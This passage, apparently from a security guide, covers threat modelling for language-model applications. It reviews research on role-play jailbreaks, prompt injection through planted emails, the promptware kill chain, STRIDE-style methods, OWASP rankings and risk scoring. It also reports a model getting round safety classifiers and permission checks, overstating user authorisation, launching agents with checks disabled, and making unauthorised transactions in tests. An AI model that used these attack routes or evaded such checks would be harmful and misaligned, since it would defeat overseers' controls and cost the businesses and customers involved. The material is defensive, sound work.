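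If conflicts between instructions cause some jailbreaks, training a model to rank instructions should reduce jailbreaks, and Guo and colleagues found that it did. Giarrusso and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, in 1,364 conversations. DAN prompts, which combine fiction with conflicting goals, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, compared with 7 of 110 where the students used no technique. But attacks succeeded in 11.9 per cent of all conversations labelled as goal-conflicting, compared with 15.1 per cent of those labelled as impersonation and fiction. Most conversations had several labels, so neither percentage isolates the effect of a single technique.

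Another explanation is that models imitate characters. A language model learns from text in which style, speaker and subject are correlated. For example, scientists write carefully, and villains in novels rarely refuse to help with a crime. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu et al., 2023) suggests that safety training mainly shapes one character, the helpful and honest assistant. When a prompt makes another character more likely, the model's output follows that character's patterns, and the assistant's refusals become less likely.

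Collu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo give this some support. When the model played a character with an ordinary name, it fully answered none of 40 forbidden questions. With the name of an invented villain and no other description, it answered as many as 17. With fully developed villains, it answered 37, but this last step also changed the length of the conversation and how the researchers put the questions. Collu and colleagues observed only the model's output, so their account of what happens inside it remains a hypothesis. Ye and colleagues looked inside models and found that they can give text that sounds like a user the authority of a user, even when it is labelled otherwise. This supports the idea that style affects how a model treats text, though their study concerned who had written a passage, not which character the model was playing.

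Safety training may also cover fewer situations than the rest of training. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization", and Giarrusso and colleagues apply it mainly to disguised or encoded text. This mismatch helps explain why the same role-play works better on some subjects than on others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, jailbreak prompts got GPT-4 to produce hateful or abusive content in 45 per cent of attempts, compared with 76 per cent for fraud. Collu and colleagues also found hate speech harder to obtain, and suggest that words naming particular groups of people trigger refusals more readily.

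These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the cause is competing aims, developers can train the model on conflicting instructions. If it is mainly imitation, the training examples should include villains who stay in character without giving real instructions for a crime, so that the model learns to keep its limits in any role. If it is gaps in coverage, training should include more varied attacks.

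### From 2023 to 2026

Fixed jailbreak prompts have lost most of their effect on leading models since 2023, but attacks that adapt to the model's refusals still sometimes succeed. The success rates in the table come from tests that used different models, questions and definitions of success, so they can show a broad change but not a precise trend.

| Date | Models or products | Attack | Success |
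|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 | 78 public prompts, nearly all with pretending | 83% and 66% of attempts on restricted subjects |
| November 2024 | 17 chatbot products | DAN | 7.5–9.2%, depending on the goal |
| November 2024 | The same products | Other role-play characters | 48.5–69.9% |
| November 2024 | The same products | Storytelling | 52.1–73.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | Fixed templates, some with role-play | 0.18% and 0.04% of attempts |
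| June 2026 | The same models | One-shot persuasion, some with role-play | 3.7% and 0.5% |
| June 2026 | The same models | Adaptive search | 11.5% and 6.1% of requests |

The 2023 figures come from Liu and colleagues' counts and exclude two subjects that OpenAI's models did not restrict at the time. The researchers also compared several versions of DAN. One from February 2023 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, and one from March succeeded in all 200. They attribute the difference to OpenAI blocking older versions while users wrote new ones.

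By November 2024, DAN prompts were mostly blocked, but role-play in general was not. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports tests by Palo Alto Networks' research team on finished products, including any filters their makers had added. Stories and invented characters still drew forbidden answers about half the time or more, but they did not reveal system prompts. Among the single-message methods, only direct commands to ignore earlier instructions did that, in 9.9 per cent of attempts. On the much smaller Minerva-7B, however, DAN prompts extracted parts of the system prompt.

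Collu and colleagues first published their persona study in 2023 and later added models released up to 2025. All six models they tested are now old. Their villain personas drew out forbidden information on 38 of 40 test questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 39 with GPT-4o-mini, and all 40 with both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, they ran each question 20 times and counted it as a success if any run worked, so a score of 40 does not mean that every attempt worked. They tried only two questions on the newest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The attack worked on both questions, which shows that it was possible on those models, but two questions are too few to estimate how often it would work.

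*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged each apparent success, which counted only if at least two of them agreed. Some attacks used fixed templates, including DAN-style role-play, a frame resembling an encyclopedia article, and encodings unrelated to role-play. Adaptive attacks used another language model to rewrite a request after each refusal.

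The success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks have different denominators. Franco tried six templates on each request and divided by all 46,956 attempts, but counted each adaptive search once, although a search includes many prompts. The templates worked on at most 1.1 per cent of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.3 per cent for Fable 5, even if every success involved a different request. Adaptive attacks therefore did succeed more often than fixed ones, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests.

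Adaptive attacks that succeeded usually did so within one or two rewrites, without a human expert. Success rates varied by subject, from 3.0 to 27.6 per cent for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. In the successful examples that Franco describes, the model accepted a new context for the request, such as an authorised professional purpose. Known role-play prompts now fail almost every time, but models remain vulnerable to a well-chosen context. The tests did not include the filters and monitoring used in finished products, which would lower the success rates.

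Laboratories report mixed results for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which some attacking models produced fixed jailbreaks and others adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI found that Astra resisted both kinds of attack better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept some attackers out of training to check whether the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks. In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for Sol.

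In one test, Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. Claims to be a developer, or to have found a special mode, are attempts of this general kind. The test is now too easy to measure further progress, and its result does not apply to other attacks. The security company Gray Swan tested instructions planted in outside content, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5 per cent of scenarios.

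Progress has been less even at Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Over several turns, it did about as well as Mythos 5. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. A customer posing as the shop's manager would exploit this weakness.

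A test result also applies only to the model version and safeguards tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test on biological misuse that did not involve role-play. An early variant of the model rarely refused when OpenAI had switched off its classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A shop that rents a model through an API should check which safeguards come with it before relying on a published figure.

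### Defences and the harmless role-play they block

Model makers train their models against attacks, including attacks that other models generate. This training can make a model refuse too much. A model that learns to avoid dark characters would fail a novelist who needs a convincing poisoner, a history teacher who wants pupils to question a dictator, and a lonely person who wants a companion who stays in character.

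The newest reports suggest that models now refuse fewer harmless requests. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer needless warnings. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These results cover requests in general, and fiction is only part of what people ask for, so a model with a low average refusal rate could still refuse harmless fiction often. A company whose product depends on role-play should test the model on its own harmless scenes.

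Classifiers are another defence. Anthropic's article on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 describes them as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous uses. A classifier has the advantage of not playing the role, but it processes the same misleading text and can misclassify it. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless or borderline uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to block something than Opus 5's, a difference that someone teaching a security course would notice.

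Unit 42 recommends setting content filters to their strongest level. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harmless role-play a product receives. Suppose two products each have 1,000 conversations a day, two of which involve hostile role-play. Both use a filter that catches 90 per cent of hostile role-play and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless role-play.

| Product | Harmless role-play conversations | Hostile ones blocked | Harmless ones blocked |
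|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's chatbot | 18 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| A language-teaching chatbot | 798 | 1.8 | 39.9 |

The shop blocks one harmless conversation for every two hostile ones, while the language school blocks about 22 harmless ones for each hostile one. The school's pupils would soon stop practising. A weaker filter and a check on the model's output would suit the school better, because a pupil's pretend quarrel with a waiter produces nothing dangerous.

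Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether their taxonomy helps a model detect jailbreaks. GPT-5 recognised 65.9 per cent of 91 successful jailbreak conversations without the taxonomy and 78.0 per cent with it. The test included no harmless conversations, so it does not show how many innocent stories GPT-5 would have flagged. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 identified only 26 per cent of the correct technique families on average, so automatic labels are not a reliable way for a team to tell which kind of role-play it is facing.

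Some restrictions apply only to certain users. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, though the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. OpenAI can also make refusals stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Targeting restrictions this way spares most people the inconvenience but burdens those the system misjudges. It may take an adult for a teenager and deny them a harmless companion, or treat a crime writer as a risky user.

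Banning role-play altogether would be hard for a general assistant because, as Collu and colleagues point out, people use it to improve the quality and accuracy of a model's writing as well as for entertainment. The shop can adopt a stricter policy, since customers tracking a parcel seldom need role-play. It can use the system prompt to instruct the model to politely decline to play other characters and return to the order. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat product improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and over several turns. Such instructions are worth having, although a persuasive user may still get past them.

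### Why permission checks hold in any role

A permission check outside the model does not depend on the character the model plays. Suppose a customer persuades the chatbot that it is a store director with unlimited powers, and it outputs a call to refund £500. The refund code decides by a rule of the form

allow = f (account, order, amount, total refunded today)

The code takes the account from the login session, the order from the database and the total from the payment records. The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The code rejects the call because £500 exceeds the £20 limit. The story may have changed which call the model output, but it is not an input to *f*. At worst, role-play can make the model request everything its tools allow. The limits in the code therefore determine the largest possible loss, which the shop can calculate without predicting any prompt.

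This protection fails if the decision depends on a fact taken from the conversation. If the refund tool has a field for a manager's approval and the model fills it in, the tool can accept an approval from a manager who exists only in the role-play. This is another reason to accept approvals only from the staff system.

The model must also be unable to switch the check off. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. These events made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. They involved no attacker or role-play, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. The shop should run its refund check on a server where the model cannot change the code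 or settings, and should reject the refund if the check stops working.

Instructions to the model are a useful addition to controls enforced by the surrounding system, but a poor substitute for them. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing tasks, each of which had a safe solution. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8 per cent of the relevant tests. With a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate was 4.3 per cent. The same policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. The tests were harder than ordinary work, so these rates do not predict everyday errors, but they show that a capable model can break a rule it has been given. A payment system can prevent unauthorised transactions by refusing any that lack a recorded confirmation.

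## What STRIDE misses and the methods made to fill the gaps

STRIDE has helped researchers find real faults in language model applications. In *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied it to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers customise with instructions, files and connections to other services. They identified 26 attack routes, with at least two kinds of attack in each STRIDE category, and showed that 19 were at least partly achievable. They avoided attacks that might have harmed the live system, and none of the other seven routes failed a test, so 19 out of 26 is not a success rate for STRIDE.

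Before applying the categories, the researchers asked whether the attacker might be the developer of a custom GPT, its user, or both together. They also listed the five channels through which data moves: conversation, files, the network, program commands and logins to other services. The six STRIDE categories do not prompt a team to make either list, and both lists affected the results. A team that thinks only about hostile users would miss a custom GPT that corrects someone's tax form while copying the personal details in it.

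Many of the faults were ordinary software problems, which STRIDE is well suited to finding. For example, users could obtain files that a developer had uploaded because the platform kept users' and developers' files in the same virtual machine.

For a healthcare assistant that answers patients and doctors, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, used STRIDE per element. Their diagram has five outside parties, 33 data flows, four data stores and seven processes. With two checks for each outside party, three for each flow, four for each store and six for each process, that gives up to

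5 × 2 + 33 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 7 × 6 = 167 checks

The study reports results for one element of each type and included no attacks, so it shows only that the method produces an orderly list of plausible threats. Its finding about prompt injection is useful in practice. The threat appears both on the flow from the user to the web application, where security staff can filter messages, and in the model, which data scientists can train to resist it. These two groups often work separately, and each might assume the other has dealt with the problem.

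The way a team draws the language model in its diagram changes which threats it checks for. Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to run the model on their own servers, so they drew it as a process and gave it six checks, where a data store would have had four. They would have drawn a model rented through an API as an outside party and checked it only for spoofing and repudiation. The shop rents its model, so the least predictable part of its system would get the fewest checks. It can compensate by looking closely at prompt assembly and output handling, which are processes it controls.

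None of the 167 checks concerns whether the medical advice is correct. Nagaraja and Bahsi left over-reliance out of scope and assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy. That limit is fair for a paper, but a hospital could not safely make the same assumption.

### Harm without an attacker

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the chatbot tells a customer 60. The customer waits six weeks and loses the money. Nobody impersonated anyone, altered any data or gained a permission. A team could file the error under tampering because the information is wrong, but an engineer would then search in vain for whoever changed it. The wrong answer fits Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat, a possible event with an undesirable effect, but it fits none of their six categories.

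Other failures fit STRIDE just as badly. Staff might approve every large refund the chatbot recommends without opening the order, so the approval step shown on the diagram would protect nothing. The chatbot might ask for more proof from customers who write imperfect English. A customer might ask why the shop rejected a claim, and even a complete log would not contain the reason. Repudiation is the closest STRIDE category to this last case, but it concerns whether an event happened and who caused it, not the reasons for a decision.

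A security team could reasonably leave all this to quality testers and lawyers so that its own list of threats is shorter and easier to finish, but that division works less well once the model's output triggers actions. If the chatbot wrongly classes a parcel as lost and calls the refund tool, the shop loses the same £15 as it would to a planted email. Checking the courier's records before each refund would prevent both losses.

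### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published *PHANTOM-B* in July 2026 for the parts of a system that involve a language model. A team starts with an ordinary data flow diagram and marks those parts. It then uses eight prompts for possible problems, whose initials spell the method's name, to look for specific ways each problem could occur there.

| Prompt | What it covers | A question for the shop |
|---|---|---|
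| Prompt injection | Input that works as an instruction | What could an email in the mailbox make the model do? |
| Hallucination | Output that conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense | What happens if the chatbot invents a returns rule? |
| Anthropomorphization | Treating the model as a being with intentions or a conscience | Are we expecting the model to feel bound by a rule? |
| Non-explainability | Decisions that nobody can account for | Can staff justify a refused refund? |
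| Training issues | Accidental or deliberate faults in the training data | What do we know about how the supplier trained the model? |
| Over-reliance | Accepting output because checking it takes time or money | Do staff open the order before approving a refund? |
| Missing security engineering | Ordinary faults, which adding a model can magnify | Has anyone tested the login and the refund code? |
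| Biases | Skewed answers that come from data, training or instructions | Do some groups of customers get refunds less often? |

At the end the team has a list of specific threats but no fixes. Shostack left defences out because other guides cover them and because they change faster than the threats do. The list is also only for organisations that call a model, so a company that trains one needs something else. Every team still needs STRIDE for the rest of the system.

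Shostack calls the entries prompts rather than categories because a team may find a real threat and then struggle to decide which heading it belongs under. For example, if a model invents a returns rule and staff repeat it to customers, the threat involves both hallucination and over-reliance, but the team only has to write it down once.

The advice on explanations is particularly useful. Asking the model to explain a decision is a poor way to justify it, because the model generates a plausible account and has no accurate record of how it produced the answer. The shop could instead let the model collect the facts and have code apply the refund rule, so that staff could point to the condition the claim failed.

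Some of Shostack's reasoning has weaker support. Shostack wonders whether telling a model not to do something makes it more likely to do it. Anthropic found that safety instructions in a system prompt improved its model's handling of harmful requests, which suggests otherwise. Shostack also describes models as very bad at maths, which is no longer true of the leading ones. However, even a model that is excellent at maths can give a customer the wrong returns period if it retrieves an out-of-date help page.

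### A catalogue, a set of layers and an extra letter

A team that has identified a general threat may want to know how attackers carry it out. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS, which includes the entry on jailbreaks discussed earlier. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. A team that has written "tampering" beside prompt assembly can look up the relevant techniques and check whether any would work on its product. Other teams and security tools use the same names for these techniques.

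ATLAS also has gaps. In 2024, Nagaraja and Bahsi compared it with the ten risks then on OWASP's list and found direct counterparts for all but insecure output handling, excessive agency and over-reliance. This is probably because ATLAS catalogues attackers' actions, not design faults or users' misplaced trust. Nagaraja and Bahsi added the first two missing risks to their own list of attacks. MITRE may have revised ATLAS since then, so a team should check the current version.

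MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, is for systems of AI agents. A team describes its system in seven layers, lists the threats to each, and then looks for threats that pass from one layer to another. The layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. In the shop, the rented model belongs to foundation models, the help pages and mailbox to data operations, the software that assembles prompts and runs tools to agent frameworks, and the logs to evaluation and observability. Security and compliance applies to all the other layers.

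The search across layers is the most useful part of MAESTRO for a system like the shop's. A planted email enters through data operations and causes harm through the agent framework, so a team that examined each layer separately could miss the connection. A good data flow diagram would show the same path. With one model and two tools, the shop probably does not need seven layers. Shostack judges that MAESTRO takes very high effort to learn, partly because it does not follow the four questions that most threat modellers already know.

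*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE categories and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, context poisoning (corrupting what an agent has stored or retrieved), unsafe tool calls and the subversion of an agent's reasoning. Grouping these threats together may spare a team some argument over whether a planted email counts as tampering or elevation. But the new category covers only attacks, so neither ASTRIDE nor STRIDE has a category for the wrong returns period.

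ASTRIDE is also software. A user submits a picture of the system, such as a data flow diagram. Three models that can process images each list threats, the affected components and possible fixes. Another language model combines the lists into one threat model.

The evidence for its accuracy is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the image models on about 1,200 diagrams that software had generated and labelled, which leaves about 200 for the final test. They report how the training error fell, with signs of overfitting, and compare a few outputs from before and after training. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, but also found context poisoning and an unsafe tool call after it. A model trained on examples labelled with those threats will list more of them. The paper gives no figures for false alarms or missed threats, so it is unclear whether the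 longer list is better.

ASTRIDE's output is therefore a first draft that someone who knows the system has to check. Over-reliance is a risk too. Shostack describes a student on a training course who thought a language model's diagram was "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had just discussed why they matter.

### Attacks as a series of stages

STRIDE and its relatives produce lists of threats, which do not show the order of steps in an attack. Security analysts describe that order as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages that a defender can try to interrupt. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose seven stages for attacks that begin with a prompt. They argue that such attacks now resemble malware, and that defending only against prompt injection leaves the later stages undefended.

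| Stage | Meaning | What could interrupt it in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the context | Keeping outside emails out of most conversations |
| Privilege escalation | The model does what it would otherwise refuse | Training, and checks that do not depend on the model |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker's text makes the model reveal what it can reach | Few tools and no secrets in the context |
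| Persistence | Hostile text stays in memory or stored documents | No shared memory, and approval before help pages change |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions later | No general web access |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or systems | No tool for sending emails |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets data, money or another result | Refund limits and restricted destinations |

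An analyst can apply this kill chain to a planned system to find where to put defences, or to a past incident to work out how far the attack got and which control stopped it or should have. Reconnaissance comes after access, not before it as in older kill chains, because attackers can use injected text to make the model explore the system from inside.

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 prominent studies and incidents. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in their abstract but at least 15 in their introduction, so 15 is the safer minimum. They also found that attacks had grown from three stages to as many as five over three years. Prominent cases are likely to be more elaborate than most, so these counts don't show how many stages a typical attack has.

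They accept that attackers may skip or merge stages. At the shop, the planted email that triggers a £15 refund needs only initial access and an action on the objective, with no jailbreak. A team that put all its effort into the second stage, jailbreaking, would leave this route open.

### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in early August 2026. It is a ranked list of risks with explanations, attack scenarios and suggested safeguards, rather than a method for searching a diagram. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, says the risks were purely theoretical when the project first made the list. The order below comes from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

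| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

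Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, and excessive agency rose by three. Both moves reflect the spread of agents, which can turn one request into many model calls and act on a wrong conclusion. Improper output handling fell the most, although OWASP widened its scope to include things such as displays that automatically fetch outside content. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent, not to output handling becoming safe.

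For the first time, OWASP combined its members' votes with a record of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers found 6,639 of them, about 86 per cent, detailed enough to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for a quarter, so one unusual year could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Invicti gives the same counts and weights. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's own announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents, so the exact figures are second-hand.

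Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the largest difference between the two rankings. It rose two places as a result. This is the best evidence that STRIDE's main gap matters in practice, because a model can cause harm by giving false information without any attacker. However, the size of the difference depends partly on the sources. A database of AI harms includes wrong answers and a vulnerability database mostly doesn't, so a different mix would have produced a different rank.

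The ranking describes the industry as a whole, so a particular product may need a different order. Vector and embedding weaknesses are ninth, but they include retrieval that gives one customer another's documents, which would be among the worst failures for the shop. The list also treats the model mainly as a component, and OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, for models that act through tools. The shop's chatbot answers questions and pays refunds, so its team should read both lists.

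OWASP's main advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Larry Maccherone, a software company founder also quoted by ReversingLabs, agrees in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more and more approval steps. He thinks nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on each run. He would rather give agents better feedback so that they detect and repair their own failures. Feedback would help the shop find a faulty rule only after the money has gone, whereas a refund limit works on the first attempt, so the shop has good reason to use both.

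### Does good defence hide prompt injection?

Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would have missed the top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defense effect": teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

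The published weights alone do not explain why prompt injection ranks first. Suppose OWASP had averaged ranks, and both the vote and the incidents had placed sensitive information disclosure second. It would then score ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, would score at least ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 11 = 3.5 and lose the top place. OWASP must therefore have used something other than plain ranks, such as the size of each risk's lead in the vote, or added its own judgement.

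The explanation is plausible, but a low count is compatible with several others. The number of recorded cases depends on a chain of quantities:

recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share reported × share filed as prompt injection

The figures in the next table are invented. In one case defences are strong, and in the other, companies rarely notice attacks.

| | Strong defences | Poor detection |
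|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Succeed | 1% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 500 |
| Noticed | 50% | 10% |
| Reported | 20% | 20% |
| Filed as prompt injection | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 5 | 5 |

The public record is the same in both cases, although five times as many attacks succeeded in the second. OWASP assumes something like the first case, but some evidence supports parts of the second. Most of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied did not log retrieved passages, and forged system messages often worked on live websites. However, those sites were small, and OWASP's claim is about mature security teams.

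How incidents are classified may matter as much as defence. Prompt injection is a means of attack, while many of the other risks on the list describe the harm that follows. EchoLeak, for example, is publicly titled "information disclosure", although it began with a planted email. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident a single label based on its harm, they would have counted injections under other categories.

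Wilson's own remarks are also hard to reconcile with the defence effect. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both views can hold if the controls around the model prevent most of the harm, but then the surrounding system keeps the count low, rather than the model itself. Invicti's conclusion that low counts "mean the defenses are working" goes further than the evidence.

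As it stands, no count could contradict the explanation, because a high count would be taken as evidence of serious risk and a low one as evidence of good defence. The easiest test would be to reread a sample of the 6,639 incidents and record the cause of each separately from the harm. If a large share of the disclosures began with an injection, the way incidents were classified explains much of the gap.

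Companies could also share how many injection attempts they see, how many succeed and which controls they use. If good defences are keeping the number of incidents low, similar products with weaker controls should have more incidents, and fewer attacks should succeed after a company adds a control. A company could measure how many attacks go unnoticed by placing harmless test instructions in its own documents and counting how many its staff detect. An anonymous survey could estimate how many known incidents never become public.

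Any such study would have to separate real attacks from demonstrations. The public dataset *genai incidents* includes published research attacks and security testers' findings along with real breaches, so its totals partly reflect what researchers choose to study. Hugging Face Forums' *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) describes a collection of 7,725 real and research incidents labelled by OWASP risk. Researchers could sort such records by type to see whether prompt injection is common in demonstrations but rare in real attacks. That pattern would suggest that attackers have so far preferred easier methods.

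Injection belongs near the top of the shop's list, however often other companies report it, because the shop has an open mailbox and a refund tool.

### Which method for which task

None of these works contains a controlled comparison of threat modelling methods. Tao and colleagues did not have a second team apply another method to custom GPTs, and Bandara and colleagues compared models before and after training, not STRIDE with ASTRIDE. Shostack, who designed one of the methods, rates several of them in a table based on his own judgement. He rates PHANTOM-B low on both the effort needed to learn and use it and the detail it gives, and ATLAS high on both.

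To compare the methods fairly, organisers would give similar teams the same system, with faults already known to the organisers, and assign each team a method at random. They would then count the real threats each team found, the false ones it listed and the hours it spent. Until someone runs such a trial, the choice of method depends on what each was designed to do.

| Task | Method | The team starts with | The team gets | Main gap |
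|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a whole application for security threats | STRIDE | A data flow diagram | Threats listed by component | Harm without an attacker |
| Examine the parts that face the model | PHANTOM-B | The same diagram, with those parts marked | Specific threats, including errors and bias | No defences and little detail |
| Learn how attackers carry out a threat | MITRE ATLAS | A suspected threat or a past incident | Named techniques, grouped by aim | Design faults and misplaced trust |
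| Examine a system of several agents | MAESTRO | A description of the system in seven layers | Threats within and between layers | Hard to learn, in Shostack's judgement |
| Draft a threat list automatically | ASTRIDE | A picture of the system | A draft for a person to check | No published accuracy figures |
| Decide where to interrupt an attack | Attack-stage model | A planned system or a past incident | A sequence of stages and possible defences | Failures that are not attacks |
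| Check a finished list for omissions | OWASP Top 10 | The team's own list of threats | Common risks and suggested safeguards | A ranking for the industry, not for one product |

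## Scoring threats and testing whether safeguards work

A list of threats is usually longer than a small team can deal with at once, so most teams score each threat to decide which to address first. The scores depend largely on judgement, but testing can correct them if it measures the right thing.

### Likelihood times impact

The simplest method multiplies two numbers:

risk = likelihood × impact

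Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means that an attack takes significant resources and has no public tools, while 5 means that automated tools exist and need little expertise. An impact of 1 is a negligible loss of quality, and 5 is a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. The product of the two scores is Critical at 20 or more, High from 12 to 19, Medium from 6 to 11, and Low below 6.

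Two analysts may disagree about how to score the planted email that makes the shop's chatbot issue a £15 refund nobody asked for. One gives it a likelihood of 4, because anyone can send an email, and an impact of 3, because the shop loses money. Multiplying these gives a score of 12, which is High. The other gives it an impact of 2, because the £100 daily limit keeps the loss small. That lowers the score to 8, which is Medium, and the repair may wait another month.

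Neither analyst has made a mistake, but such disagreements often change a threat's class. In the five-by-five grid of possible scores, 18 of the 40 pairs of neighbouring squares fall into different classes. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend on the analyst and plan a study with several assessors. The class limits can also be unclear. A score of 20 is Critical in their text, but must be above 20 in the caption of their scoring chart, and the main threat in their case study scored exactly 20.

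### DREAD

Microsoft tried to reduce such arguments by asking more questions. Its DREAD method, which a talk by Shostack (2008) dates to about 2002, covers damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Chapter 3 – Threat Modeling*, part of a retired Microsoft guide for web developers, rates each from 1 to 3 and adds the ratings. A total of 12 to 15 is High, 8 to 11 is Medium and 5 to 7 is Low. In the guide's example, SQL injection gets 2 for discoverability and 3 for everything else, for a total of 14.

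The shop's team might rate the planted refund 3 for exploitability and 2 for everything else, for a total of 11, or Medium. If someone then publishes the method, discoverability rises to 3 and the total to 12, or High, although nothing in the shop has changed. *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, criticises discoverability for this reason. It also objects that raters cannot agree on what separates a 6 from a 7 on the original ten-point scale, that teams set an arbitrary score above which they fix things, and that DREAD ignores the cost of a repair. DREAD scores repeatedly conflicted with Microsoft's rules for flaws that outsiders reported, so the company switched to a "bug bar", a written standard for which kinds of flaw must be fixed.

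DREAD is still taught, in more than one version. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *DREAD Threat Modeling* scores each factor from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores. The retired Microsoft guide contradicts itself, because one sentence defines High as 1 and the rating table defines it as 3. In the mailing-list discussion *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Shostack (2019) argues that anyone who gets consistent scores from DREAD must have added something to it, such as examples of what counts as a 3 or a 7. Agreed examples would help with any of these scales.

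Language models make reproducibility harder to rate. The Microsoft guide reserves its top rating for attacks that work every time, so a prompt that works one time in five does not qualify, even though the attacker can send it again. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* combined STRIDE with DREAD for an application built on OpenAI's models, but its ranking left out affected users and discoverability. It also rated damage High for every STRIDE category except repudiation, so that factor did little to rank the threats.

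### CVSS and the insider

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity on a scale from 0 to 10. Moia and colleagues used the version 3.1 base score, which a published formula calculates from eight metrics: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user must do something, whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer.

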